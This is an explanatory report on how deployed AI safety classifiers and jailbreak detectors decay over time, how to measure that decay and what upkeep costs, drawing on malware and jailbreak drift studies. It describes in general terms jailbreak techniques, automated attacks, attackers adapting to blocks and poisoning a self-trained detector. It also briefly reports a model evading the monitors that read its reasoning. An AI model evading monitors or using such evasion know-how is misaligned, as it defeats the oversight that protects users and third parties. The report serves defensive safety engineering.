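# Keeping deployed AI safety classifiers accurate: how they decay, what upkeep takes and who pays

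## What a deployed safety classifier does and why its accuracy changes

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation for one defined kind of harm, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that offer AI chatbots and coding agents run several classifiers at once and use the scores to decide which conversations to block, log or send to a human reviewer. Before launch, a company can measure how often a classifier errs, but that measurement goes out of date as people who want forbidden help look for wordings that get through, ordinary users change their habits, and the company releases new models and rewrites its rules. Decay is any resulting fall in real accuracy, and upkeep is the continuing work of detecting and correcting it.

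A classifier's accuracy changes partly because of how it learns. OpenAI describes the traditional method in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Staff gather thousands of examples by hand and label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns to separate the two groups. A label is a judgement, by a person or a trusted system, of whether an item is harmful under the current policy. Training does not use the text of the policy directly. The classifier in effect records how people applied one version of the rules to one batch of examples, so a company that changes the rules has to train it again.

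An alternative is a model that takes in the policy along with the content each time it classifies something, so a developer can edit the policy without retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, work this way, as does OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner. Safety reasoning can take a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a gpt-oss-safeguard model working straight from the policy. Label-trained classifiers therefore remain in use and still need to be kept current.

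### The layers around a model

Classifiers are one of several safeguards against misuse. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey from an AI policy research group, sorts five practices into three levels. At the model level, developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and adjust the model's behaviour in later training. The deployment level covers access control and monitoring, which includes live classifiers. GovAI places the fifth practice, evaluation before release, at the governance level because its results shape the release conditions and the design of the other safeguards.

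*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, divides safety measures differently. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), lists the four layers OpenAI describes: training the model to behave as its developers intend; limiting the files, tools and networks it can reach; blocking dangerous requests and actions; and monitoring for odd behaviour with people ready to step in. OpenAI assumes that any one layer may fail and wants another to limit the damage. While a model is still in research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. After public release, it relies mainly on the model's training, on classifiers and on investigation after the fact.

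These layers check a user's message and the model's reply in roughly this order. An input classifier scores the prompt. If the prompt passes, the language model begins to process it, and a probe can then score the exchange. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to a reply) instead of its text. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, a probe adds little computation. An output classifier then scores the reply. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers paired an input classifier with an output classifier. Probes are fairly new in this role. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added them to its defences against cyber misuse, calling them activation classifiers, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026, already described them as a practical,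 deployed part of the safeguards on leading models.

A developer can respond to a high classifier score by steering the model's reply instead of stopping it. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers, which are versions of its model Claude. Several run at once, each detecting a different type of harm. When one indicates that a user may be trying to produce spam or malicious software, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's system prompt, the standing text that guides its behaviour, to steer the reply. The company stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

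Much of the design depends on the volume of text to be checked. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words), and no company can afford to use its best reviewer on all of them. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out whatever touches the subject, and Safety Reasoner examines only that. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar process for monitoring the company's own AI agents for misconduct, which starts with probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and then automated investigation and human response. Such a cascade saves a great deal of money, but anything the cheap first stage misses never reaches the more careful second stage, so improving the second stage doesn't help catch it.

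Offline monitoring checks conversations after they happen, using slower and more powerful tools than live blocking allows. Some misuse can be detected only this way, because each message looks innocent on its own. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns across an account, which can expose an automated influence campaign that would be undetectable from any single prompt. It also compares account activity with typical usage and monitors forums where attackers trade methods. After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users engaged in cyberattacks, biological misuse or illicit copying of its models, 日本時事新聞 reports. Because they work after the fact, investigators can combine evidence from several accounts.

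The last layer is action against the account. Anthropic sends warnings and, in severe cases, closes accounts. OpenAI has trained its model GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from higher-risk accounts. Businesses that build on a company's model can lose access as a group. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guidance for developers using GPT-5, the company sorts requests by risk. If a customer organisation repeatedly produces high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. Customers can attach an identifier to each end user so that OpenAI can block the individual instead. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, mentions that customers may also run their own classifiers and user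 monitoring.

Monitoring works only if the signals from these layers trigger a timely response, such as human review, an access restriction or a rollback of the system, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes explicit. Outsiders know more about which layers exist than about how well they perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on safeguards in real use limited and notes that developers differ widely in how much they share.

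### How to score a classifier

A classifier gives each item a score and acts on items that score above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. That choice affects both the miss rate, which is the share of harmful items the classifier lets through, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. OpenAI tunes its fast first-stage classifiers to miss few harmful items, which is sensible where a second stage can clear the false alarms.

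Neither rate gives the chance that a particular flag is right. For that one needs the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

When harm is very rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, and even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Precision can also change when the classifier has not. If the number of harmful conversations doubles while both error rates stay the same, precision nearly doubles too, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the classifier. It is therefore better to define decay by the two error rates.

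### Four causes of decay

Drift is a change over time in what the classifier receives or in what counts as harmful. It has four main sources, which require different repairs.

A classifier's miss rate can rise even when the classifier hasn't changed, because people change their behaviour to escape detection. This is called adversarial drift. For example, someone might find that a request for malicious code gets through when it is presented as a debugging exercise, and post the method on a hacker forum for others to copy. Such methods are called jailbreaks when they get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Known jailbreaks accumulate over time. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods to make sure its defences still covered them, and separately used its newest automated attackers to look for new ones. Re-running old jailbreaks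 helps prevent them from working again, but it cannot show how the classifier will perform against a method that no tester has thought of yet.

Ordinary use can change without any ill intent. GovAI (2026), in its annual report for 2025, describes people with no technical background suddenly building complex software, and others spending much of their day talking to AI systems for work, study or company. A cyber classifier whose harmless examples came mainly from professional programmers would now receive many awkwardly phrased requests from beginners about passwords, network access or scraping a website. False alarms would probably rise, and misses can also rise if harmful requests are harder to distinguish from the new traffic.

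The company's own releases are a third source. OpenAI gives an example from its work on models that run unattended for hours or days. Many safety controls examine one action at a time and block it or ask the user for approval. This is not enough when a model pursues a goal through a long chain of actions, because every step of a harmful plan can look acceptable. The classifier may be as good as ever at the task it was built for, but the product now needs it to do a different one. A new model can also make a monitor less reliable in subtler ways. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, and under adversarial testing it could sometimes evade the monitors that read that reasoning. Those monitors look for misbehaviour by the model rather than by users, but any classifier that reads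 a model's output or activations was also fitted to a particular model.

A model that refuses more harmful requests can make its output classifier look worse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer harmful replies then reach the classifier, but those that do come from jailbreaks that worked on a more resistant model, so they may well be harder to recognise. The classifier's miss rate could rise even as the whole system lets less harm through.

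Finally, the policy can change, which changes the right answers. This happened to OpenAI when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a collection of moderation examples it had released in 2022. Its rules had since changed, so it had to adapt one of its policies before the comparison made sense. A classifier trained on the 2022 labels would have kept applying the 2022 rules, and some of its verdicts would have been wrong by the newer standard from the day the policy changed.

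In practice, the causes overlap. OpenAI often starts a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns the risks of real use, so a launch can change the model, the traffic and the rules within a few weeks. A rise in errors after such a launch could come from any or all of these changes.

### Decay and a poor start

Some classifiers were never as accurate as their launch tests suggested. For example, a company might measure a miss rate of 5% on prompts that its own testers wrote, while real attackers write differently and get 20% of their prompts through from the first day. If an audit six months later finds the 20% rate, the classifier will seem to have decayed even though its accuracy has not changed. The company needs better launch tests and broader training data, because retraining more often on the same kind of examples would not close the gap.

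Published figures on attacks rarely show whether a classifier has become weaker or was weak from the start. In its Second Key Update (2025), the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would correspond to only about 7% per attempt, which shows how much persistence alone can help an attacker. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from each failure. The figure describes safeguards at one moment, so only a second measurement, by the same method on later traffic, would show whether they had become weaker. The same is true of Google DeepMind's work on classifiers against cyber misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested, a weakness the company knew of at the outset.

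### Why a rising miss rate is hard to see

In this invented example, a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Harm this rare is a reasonable assumption for the most serious categories. The table compares daily results at launch, when the miss rate is 5%, with daily results after it has risen to 20%.

| | At launch | After decay |
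|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 20% |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total flags | about 10,095 | about 10,080 |
| Precision | 0.94% | 0.79% |

Four times as many harmful conversations now get through, but the daily count of flags has dropped by only 15 in ten thousand. If harmless conversations set off the classifier independently of one another, the daily number of false alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100. To detect a drop of 15 from the count alone, with ordinary statistical confidence, the company would have to compare the daily counts from roughly a year before the change with those from a year after it. This assumes a perfectly steady false alarm rate, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.10015% would cancel the drop.

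Human review of the flags does little to reveal the decay. A team that reads 200 randomly chosen flags a day would find on average 1.9 harmful conversations at launch and 1.6 after the decay, a difference too small to notice in a week. The team also wouldn't see the 20 missed conversations, because the classifier never flagged them.

False alarms are easier to notice than misses. If the false alarm rate doubled to 0.2%, flags would rise to about 20,000 a day and the affected users would complain. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and promised to keep adjusting them to reduce the interruptions. Users have no reason to report a miss that gave them forbidden help, so a company that relies on complaints and flag counts will tend to loosen its classifier, even when misses are rising.

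### Who may bear the cost

The company pays for computing power, new labels and the staff who investigate and retrain. Its customers are affected when a false alarm interrupts their work or a whole organisation loses access because of one user's conduct. Reviewers spend their working days reading what the classifiers flag, some of it distressing. Third parties, who may never have used the product, suffer the fraud, intrusion or abuse that a conversation the classifiers missed helped to bring about.

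## Measuring how fast accuracy falls, with tests in time order

A company can barely detect a rising miss rate from flag counts, but it can measure the rate on stored examples if each has a date and a trustworthy label. Whether any decay shows up depends on how the company splits those examples between training and testing.

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling the labelled examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. Suppose a new jailbreak spread in September. After shuffling, some copies of it land in the training set and others in the test set, and the classifier catches the test copies because it has trained on near-identical ones. When the jailbreak first appeared, nobody had copies to train on. Because a random split tests the classifier on material like its training data, it doesn't measure decay, which comes from material unlike that data.

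In a time-ordered test, the tester trains the classifier and sets its threshold using only examples dated before a cutoff. The tester then freezes both, divides the later examples into equal periods, such as months, and calculates the miss rate and false alarm rate for each period. Plotting those rates against the classifier's age gives a decay curve.

Good data for measuring how fast accuracy falls are scarce. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, notes that most security datasets have no usable dates, and that a single snapshot can't reveal drift however it is split. Jailbreak research has the same problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used real jailbreak texts, but the experimenters chose when the attacks began, so the test did not follow a natural sequence of events. The longest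 records come from research on Android malware, where a public archive holds millions of dated apps.

### How far malware scores fell

By 2018, researchers had published F1 scores as high as 0.99 for Android malware detectors. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of malicious items a detector catches. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that faulty tests had inflated these figures. The team gathered 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. When the team split the apps randomly into training and test sets, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When it trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, Drebin scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

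Malware comes in families of close variants, which explains much of the gap. A random split will usually put at least one member of every family into the training set, while in real use whole families arrive that the detector has no examples of. The team set three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each test period, harmful and harmless items must come from the same dates.
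3. The share of harmful items in the test must match the share in real use.

The rule about matching dates is needed because, if the malicious apps in a collection are older than the harmless ones, a detector can score well just by recognizing which version of Android an app was written for. The rule about shares matters because F1 depends on the proportion of malware. When the team raised malware to 90% of both the training and the test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with random splits and 0.96 in time order, so the decay almost disappeared. A program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95 on that test. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on a newer malware detector, still applies all three rules.

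Testers of safety classifiers can't follow the third rule literally. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a test set with a realistic mix would need 100 million conversations to include 1,000 harmful ones. Testers can instead measure the false positive and false negative rates separately, since neither depends on the mix, and then combine them with the real base rate to calculate precision.

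### One number for a whole period

To compare detectors that decay along different curves, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a summary called Area Under Time, or AUT. It averages a score over N test periods by the trapezoid rule. Write f(k) for the score in period k. Then

AUT(f, N) = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to k = N − 1.

Suppose a classifier scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.50, and the mean of those three averages is the AUT, 0.70. A classifier that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT, although it would be far better by the fourth month. AUT is therefore useful for choosing between classifiers that will go a known time without an update, but it does not measure the rate of decay. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification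 Tasks* (2025) responds to this sort of problem by also judging detectors on how steady they are over time and whether their confidence scores remain reliable.

F1 is also a poor score to use in the formula when harm is very rare. In the earlier example, where the miss rate rose from 5% to 20%, F1 would have fallen only from about 0.019 to 0.016, because false alarms far outnumber the harmful items caught. For a safety classifier, averaging the share of harmful items caught at a stated false alarm rate makes more sense.

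Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the Android data to the end of 2018, with 259,230 apps, in a study also titled *TESSERACT*. Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network using the same features, scored 0.85 and 0.84 with random splits. When trained only on data from 2014, they had AUTs of 0.50 and 0.49 over the next four years. Drebin's yearly figures fell from 0.72 to 0.51 to 0.39, then stayed at 0.39. Its quarterly figures varied much more, dropping to 0.31 early in the third year, climbing back to 0.55 late in the fourth and ending at 0.14. A test comparing only two dates could therefore give very different decay rates depending on the dates chosen.

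More recent Android data show the same general pattern. In *LAMDA* (2025), which has test data up to 2025, four common types of detector did well on apps from their training period and much worse as the apps got newer. But Kan and colleagues found much less drift in Windows programs than in Android apps, and hardly any in PDF files, although their PDF test lasted only ten weeks. So there is little reason to expect a safety classifier to decay at the Android rate, or classifiers for different harms to decay at the same rate.

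Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, examined how Drebin's scores changed on the 2014–2016 apps. Drebin scores an app by adding up the weights of its features, and flags it if the score is zero or more. The average score for malicious apps fell gradually and turned negative after about ten months, while the average for harmless apps hardly changed. Roughly 100 of more than 465,000 features accounted for most of the fall. This suggests that any time-ordered test could, with little extra work, also record the average score of the harmful items, which can start to fall before many of them drop below the threshold.

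### What the remedies bought

Pendlebury and colleagues also used their test to measure how much work some remedies take. In active learning, people label the items the classifier is least certain about, and the classifier is then retrained with them. In classification with rejection, the classifier sets uncertain items aside for someone to check instead of classifying them. The table gives the results over two years of monthly updates.

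| Remedy | Labels needed | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label the most uncertain 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Set uncertain apps aside | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave Drebin about half the improvement that labelling all of them did. The four-year study found a similar pattern: 1,993 labels raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.63, while labelling all 201,490 apps raised it to 0.79. Each of the first few hundred labels therefore improves the classifier far more, on average, than each later one.

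Rejection creates work that the table doesn't show. Drebin set aside 10,283 apps, about 14% of the total, and somebody has to examine them. At the same rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would set aside 1.4 million daily. Rejection also made MaMaDroid slightly worse. The method relies on a classifier being unsure when it is wrong, but drift can make a classifier confident in its errors.

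### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent to TESSERACT for AI misuse. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team confirmed those by hand.

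The other 3,000 are simulated. The team recovered 76 distinct jailbreaks and their vote counts over time from 188 Internet Archive snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website that used to list jailbreaks and let users vote on them. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the draws imitated novices, who pick whatever has the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who pick whatever is gaining votes fastest. Most of the jailbreaks were templates with a blank for a harmful request, so the team filled each blank with a different one from existing collections.

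The detector was Llama 3.2, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, which the team trained further to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. When it was trained only on the first month's data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, an average of about 0.6 percentage points a month. The 5.5% was measured at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the same detector missed 2.5% in the last month, so a decay rate means little without the false alarm rate.

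The detector clearly got worse, but exactly how fast is uncertain because these figures rest on small numbers. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly, there were about 390 a month, so a miss rate of 0.2% is less than one prompt. The later 5.5% is about 21 prompts, which could be copies of a handful of templates. A false alarm rate of 0.1% is about two of a month's harmless prompts. The team also ran the last-month test only once. They ran the main comparison ten times with different random seeds, and the fixed detector's average catch rate varied by about two points either way.

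### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues then tried self-training. Each week they used the current detector to label all of that week's prompts, then trained a new detector on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks on average over the whole test, and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Retraining every week on correct labels for every prompt also gave 0.3%, so on this data, people's labels after the first month did not reduce misses further.

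Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's new ones resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly, and it then learned from them before the next change. Most of the team's other experiments removed some part of that arrangement, and the benefit shrank or disappeared:

- With one week of correct labels at the start instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% at a 0.3% false alarm rate, against 0.2% with correct labels throughout. At a 1% false alarm rate it missed 2.5%, which was worse than the 2.0% of a detector that nobody had updated at all.
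- With the same one-week start and retraining every two months, it did no better than the fixed detector at a 0.3% false alarm rate.
- When the team retrained on only the most uncertain half of the prompts, misses at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, again slightly worse than no update.

That last result is the reverse of the malware finding, where the most uncertain items were the best ones to train on. The uncertain items in the malware experiments came with correct labels, whereas here the detector supplied the labels itself, and it is most likely to be wrong about uncertain prompts. A company that saves money by selecting uncertain items needs people, or another trustworthy source, to label them.

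### A separate monitor for unfamiliar attacks

Self-training is weak against attacks unlike anything the detector has learned. To catch these, the team built a second system, the active monitor, which looks at what a prompt does to a model instead of how the prompt is worded. It starts only when a moderation tool marks the model's reply as harmful. Another language model then separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. The monitor replaces that request with each of ten known harmful requests in turn, one for each type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small test model. If the replies cover at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

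The paper's abstract gives 4.1% as the share of jailbreaks this monitor missed, but its introduction gives 4.1% as the share caught. The results section supports the abstract. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, so it missed 4.1%. It caught 81.5% of all attempts, including those that failed. The paper's opening compares the 4.1% with the self-trained detector's 0.2%, but the detector's figure covers all attempts, so the monitor's comparable miss rate is 18.5%.

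The monitor did much better than the self-trained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from the collection. Both generate jailbreak text by computer search. Among the prompts that drew harmful replies, the monitor caught 79% of those made with GCG and 51% of those made with AutoDAN, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. A detector that misses 0.3% of the attacks in a slowly changing stream can thus miss nearly nine in ten of a new kind, and no one could have predicted this from its decay curve. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes another method for unfamiliar attacks but does not compare it directly with either system.

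### Which way the jailbreak estimate may be wrong

Simulating attacks from votes on a public website probably makes decay look slower than it is. The same few popular templates keep filling the sample, and a detector that has learned a template will catch every later copy. The sample includes few jailbreaks that attackers vary themselves or keep private. The harmful requests inside the templates came from fixed collections, so they did not change with the seasons or the news as real requests might. Other choices make decay look faster. For example, the team gave half the draws to the jailbreaks gaining votes fastest, which may have made new ones take over more quickly than they really did.

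A more important assumption by Piet and colleagues is that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to get round it. In 2023, people were adapting their jailbreaks to chatbots' refusals, and no one was testing wordings against this classifier. On a live service that blocks prompts, attackers learn something from every block. Measured decay would then almost certainly be faster, and self-training could become dangerous, because an attacker who got a few prompts labelled harmless would be training the next version to let them through.

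The effect of the data's age is less certain. In 2023, a template that anyone could paste often worked on chatbots, so attackers had little reason to invent new attacks. The team left out attacks spread over several messages. It also left out automated attacks, which it considered costly and rare. Attackers now have far more capable models to help them write new jailbreaks, which should make classifiers decay faster. But a classifier trained today can learn from several more years of known attacks and would probably start with fewer blind spots.

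The detector's training data may also have included some of the jailbreaks it was tested on. It uses Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, after the last jailbreak in the collection had appeared, and many of those jailbreaks were on public websites. If Meta trained the model on some of them, the test broke the rule that all training data must be older than the test data, and a detector built in early 2023 would have decayed faster. On balance, 0.6 points a month is more likely to be too low than too high for a classifier that people are trying to evade.

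### Do large pretrained models decay more slowly?

A model trained on a vast range of text might hold up better as wording changes, if it relies on broader patterns. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested a version of this idea on three tasks without attackers: telling male from female portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013, predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, and sorting scientific papers into subjects. For each type of model, they built a grid called a drift matrix. Each row is a training cutoff, each column is a test period, and each cell holds the score of a model trained on data up to that cutoff and tested on data from that period. They defined decay as the average score on the period just before the cutoff minus the average score on all later periods. They reversed the sign for the reviews, where they measured error.

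On the yearbooks, pretrained models lost between 7.9 and 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. The team had frozen these models and trained only a small final layer. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images that the team trained from scratch, lost up to 13.9 points. But the pretrained models started out less accurate, and the best of them was right on only 70.6% of later portraits, compared with 79.0% for the best convolutional network. With a cutoff of 1944, the pretrained models also lost more accuracy on average, 21.4 points compared with 16.7 for the convolutional networks.

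The text results are just as mixed. The pretrained language model DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model on Amazon reviews, but it still had a higher error on later reviews than a small model trained for the task. On scientific papers it lost 6.5 points, about twice as much as most of the others. This inconsistency is of practical interest because DeBERTa models also serve as safety classifiers, for example in ProtectAI's detector for malicious instructions hidden in text.

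These results don't show how fast large models lose accuracy. The pretrained text models in the study had at most 184 million parameters, and the team did not separate the effect of size from that of design. Even the text models it trained for the task used the output of a pretrained model. The jailbreak data are weak evidence that size helps. With no updates and a 1% false alarm rate, the 3-billion-parameter detector missed 2.0% of jailbreaks over the whole test, and one about a third as large missed 6.5%. Because these figures are averages, they don't show how much of the gap came from slower decay and how much from better accuracy at the start. An early advantage may also not last. Kan and colleagues found that DeepDrebin held up better than Drebin for two years, but that its advantage disappeared over four. A company choosing a base model should compare how accurate the candidates are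 at the age when it expects to replace them, and should not assume that the largest will need less upkeep.

### Estimating one's own decay rate

A company with a year or more of stored, dated examples can run the following procedure before it has settled anything else about upkeep.

1. **Assemble the examples.** Draw harmful and harmless items from the same months and the same products. Include harmful items that the classifier missed, found by some other route, because a set made only of past flags will show almost no misses. Label everything under the current policy, or a change of rules will look like decay. Leave out the most recent items if their labels may still change. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped their data at 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

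2. **Choose the length of a period.** Pendlebury and colleagues kept at least 1,000 apps in each. For miss rates, the number of harmful items is what counts. If the true rate is 5%, a period with 100 harmful items gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.2 points, and 1,000 items bring that down to 0.7. False alarm rates need many more harmless items, since 10,000 of them yield only about ten false alarms at a rate of 0.1%.

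3. **Look for leaks.** Check that no test item, or close copy of one, was available when the classifier was trained. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran this kind of check on a released detector, comparing its published training data with the benchmark that had made it look good. Note the release date of the base model too. Copies that really did recur in later traffic should stay in one version of the test and come out of another, since the two versions answer different questions.

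4. **Train and set the threshold on data from before the cutoff.** An archived copy of the classifier that was live at the time is better still. The harmless items used to set the threshold should come from real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on tidy, curated prompts may give a very different false alarm rate on what users actually type.

5. **Score each later period with everything frozen.** Record the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the average score of the harmful items. Score some held-out items from before the cutoff as well. If the classifier already does badly on those, it had a poor start, and only the further loss is decay.

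6. **Repeat with several cutoffs.** This fills in a drift matrix like Holzinger and Colletti's. Averaging all the cells where the classifier is one month old, then all those where it is two months old, and so on, gives a curve that depends on age and much less on whether one particular month was hard.

7. **Fit a slope and state its uncertainty.** The slope, in percentage points of misses per month at a given false alarm rate, is the decay rate that an update schedule needs. To find its margin of error, resample whole attack methods and not single prompts, because fifty copies of one jailbreak are closer to one observation than to fifty. If the curve has a sudden step, report the step, as a straight line through it would describe no actual month.

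8. **Test for jumps separately.** Remove one whole type of attack from the training data, train again, and see how much of that type the classifier catches. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) did this and found that the more a type differed from the rest, the less likely the classifier was to detect it, with appeals to ethics suffering the largest drop. Holding out whole datasets serves a similar purpose. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which ordinary splits overstated detectors' scores by several points compared with that harder test. The result is a miss rate for the first days of a new kind of attack, and it belongs beside the slope, since no schedule of regular updates will bring it down in time.

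## Noticing decay in live traffic when true labels are missing

A decay rate calculated from stored examples shows how a classifier aged in the past, but not whether a new jailbreak started working last week. To detect that, a company has to watch live traffic, where almost no conversation comes with a trustworthy label. It therefore has to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence, each of which misses different problems.

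### Shifts in the scores

The cheapest evidence is the classifier's own output. If the mix of high and low scores changes, something about the traffic has probably changed too. The monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference set of the same size from the start of monitoring. For any score x, let R(x) be the share of recent scores at or below x, and let F(x) be the same share in the reference set. The monitor calculates the largest gap between the two,

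D = max over x of |R(x) − F(x)|,

which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It raises an alarm when D passes a limit. The limit comes from 50 trial streams in which nothing changed: it is the 97th percentile of the highest values that D reached in them.

The main test combined four classifiers, five types of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs. Each run used a synthetic stream in which the change began at a known point and a paired stream with no change. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on the paired stream. With a window of 100, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to go off.

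Those are good results for a sudden surge of harmful prompts. Most of the shifted streams contained such a surge, while the reference traffic was harmless. The paper stresses that the test measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores and does not directly measure lost accuracy.

Real misuse is much harder to detect this way, because D can't move by more than the share of traffic that has changed. With two sets of 100 scores from identical traffic, D will exceed about 0.19 one time in twenty, so a change affecting much less than a fifth of the traffic is likely to go unnoticed. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and attackers alter the scores of all of them, D moves by at most 0.00001. To distinguish that from chance, each set would need about 37 billion conversations, or ten years of traffic at 10 million a day.

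Monitoring a narrower stream of traffic makes decay easier to detect. If a first-stage filter passes on the 1% of traffic that touches on biology, and all the harmful conversations are in that 1%, their share rises to one in 1,000. Sets of 3.7 million conversations would then be enough, and they would take 37 days to fill. That is still slow, and it depends on the filter passing on every harmful conversation.

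Score monitoring is better at catching changes that affect a lot of traffic at once, such as a product launch, a surge of users writing in another language, or a software fault that cuts prompts short before they reach the classifier. But its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on varied traffic, like that of a real service, until the experimenter reset the limit using representative traffic. The delay before an alarm depended on the combination of classifier and shift, so a setting that suits one classifier may not suit another. Even with a well-set limit, a false alarm in 1% of daily checks means three or four a year.

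The paper tested a way to correct the classifier automatically after an alarm, without waiting for new labels. It used conformal prediction, a method that gives each item a set of possible labels and aims to include the right one at a chosen rate. Items whose sets don't contain exactly one label are put aside as uncertain. After an alarm, the method gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. This reweighting failed silently for three of the four classifiers, because the old and new examples were so easy to separate in the classifier's internal representation that every weight fell to the minimum. Compressing the representation to 32 dimensions improved the results on one type of shift but was not tested on the others.

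Deliberate evasion is the hardest case for a score monitor to detect. A successful attack is a harmful prompt that gets a low score. Most ordinary traffic also gets low scores, so the attack blends in with the reference set. If attackers switch from prompts the classifier catches to prompts it misses, the score distribution may even look more normal than before.

### Detectable drift and dangerous drift

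A large change in traffic can be harmless, and a dangerous change can be very small. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, build a moderation system for toxic comments around this difference. They argue that a classifier can start to miss more abuse of one group while the overall wording of comments hardly changes, and that wording can change a great deal without any loss of accuracy. Their system compares each new batch of comments with a reference batch in five ways:

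- **Global drift** is the distance between the patterns of characters in the two batches.
- **Identity-harm drift** is the change in how common and how severe attacks on identity groups are.
- **Uncertainty drift** is the change in the average entropy of the classifier's predictions, which is highest when it gives a comment a 50% chance of being toxic.
- **Toxic-risk drift** is the change in the average predicted chance of toxicity and in the share of comments flagged.
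- **False-negative-risk drift** is the change in the share of all comments that are toxic and that the classifier misses.

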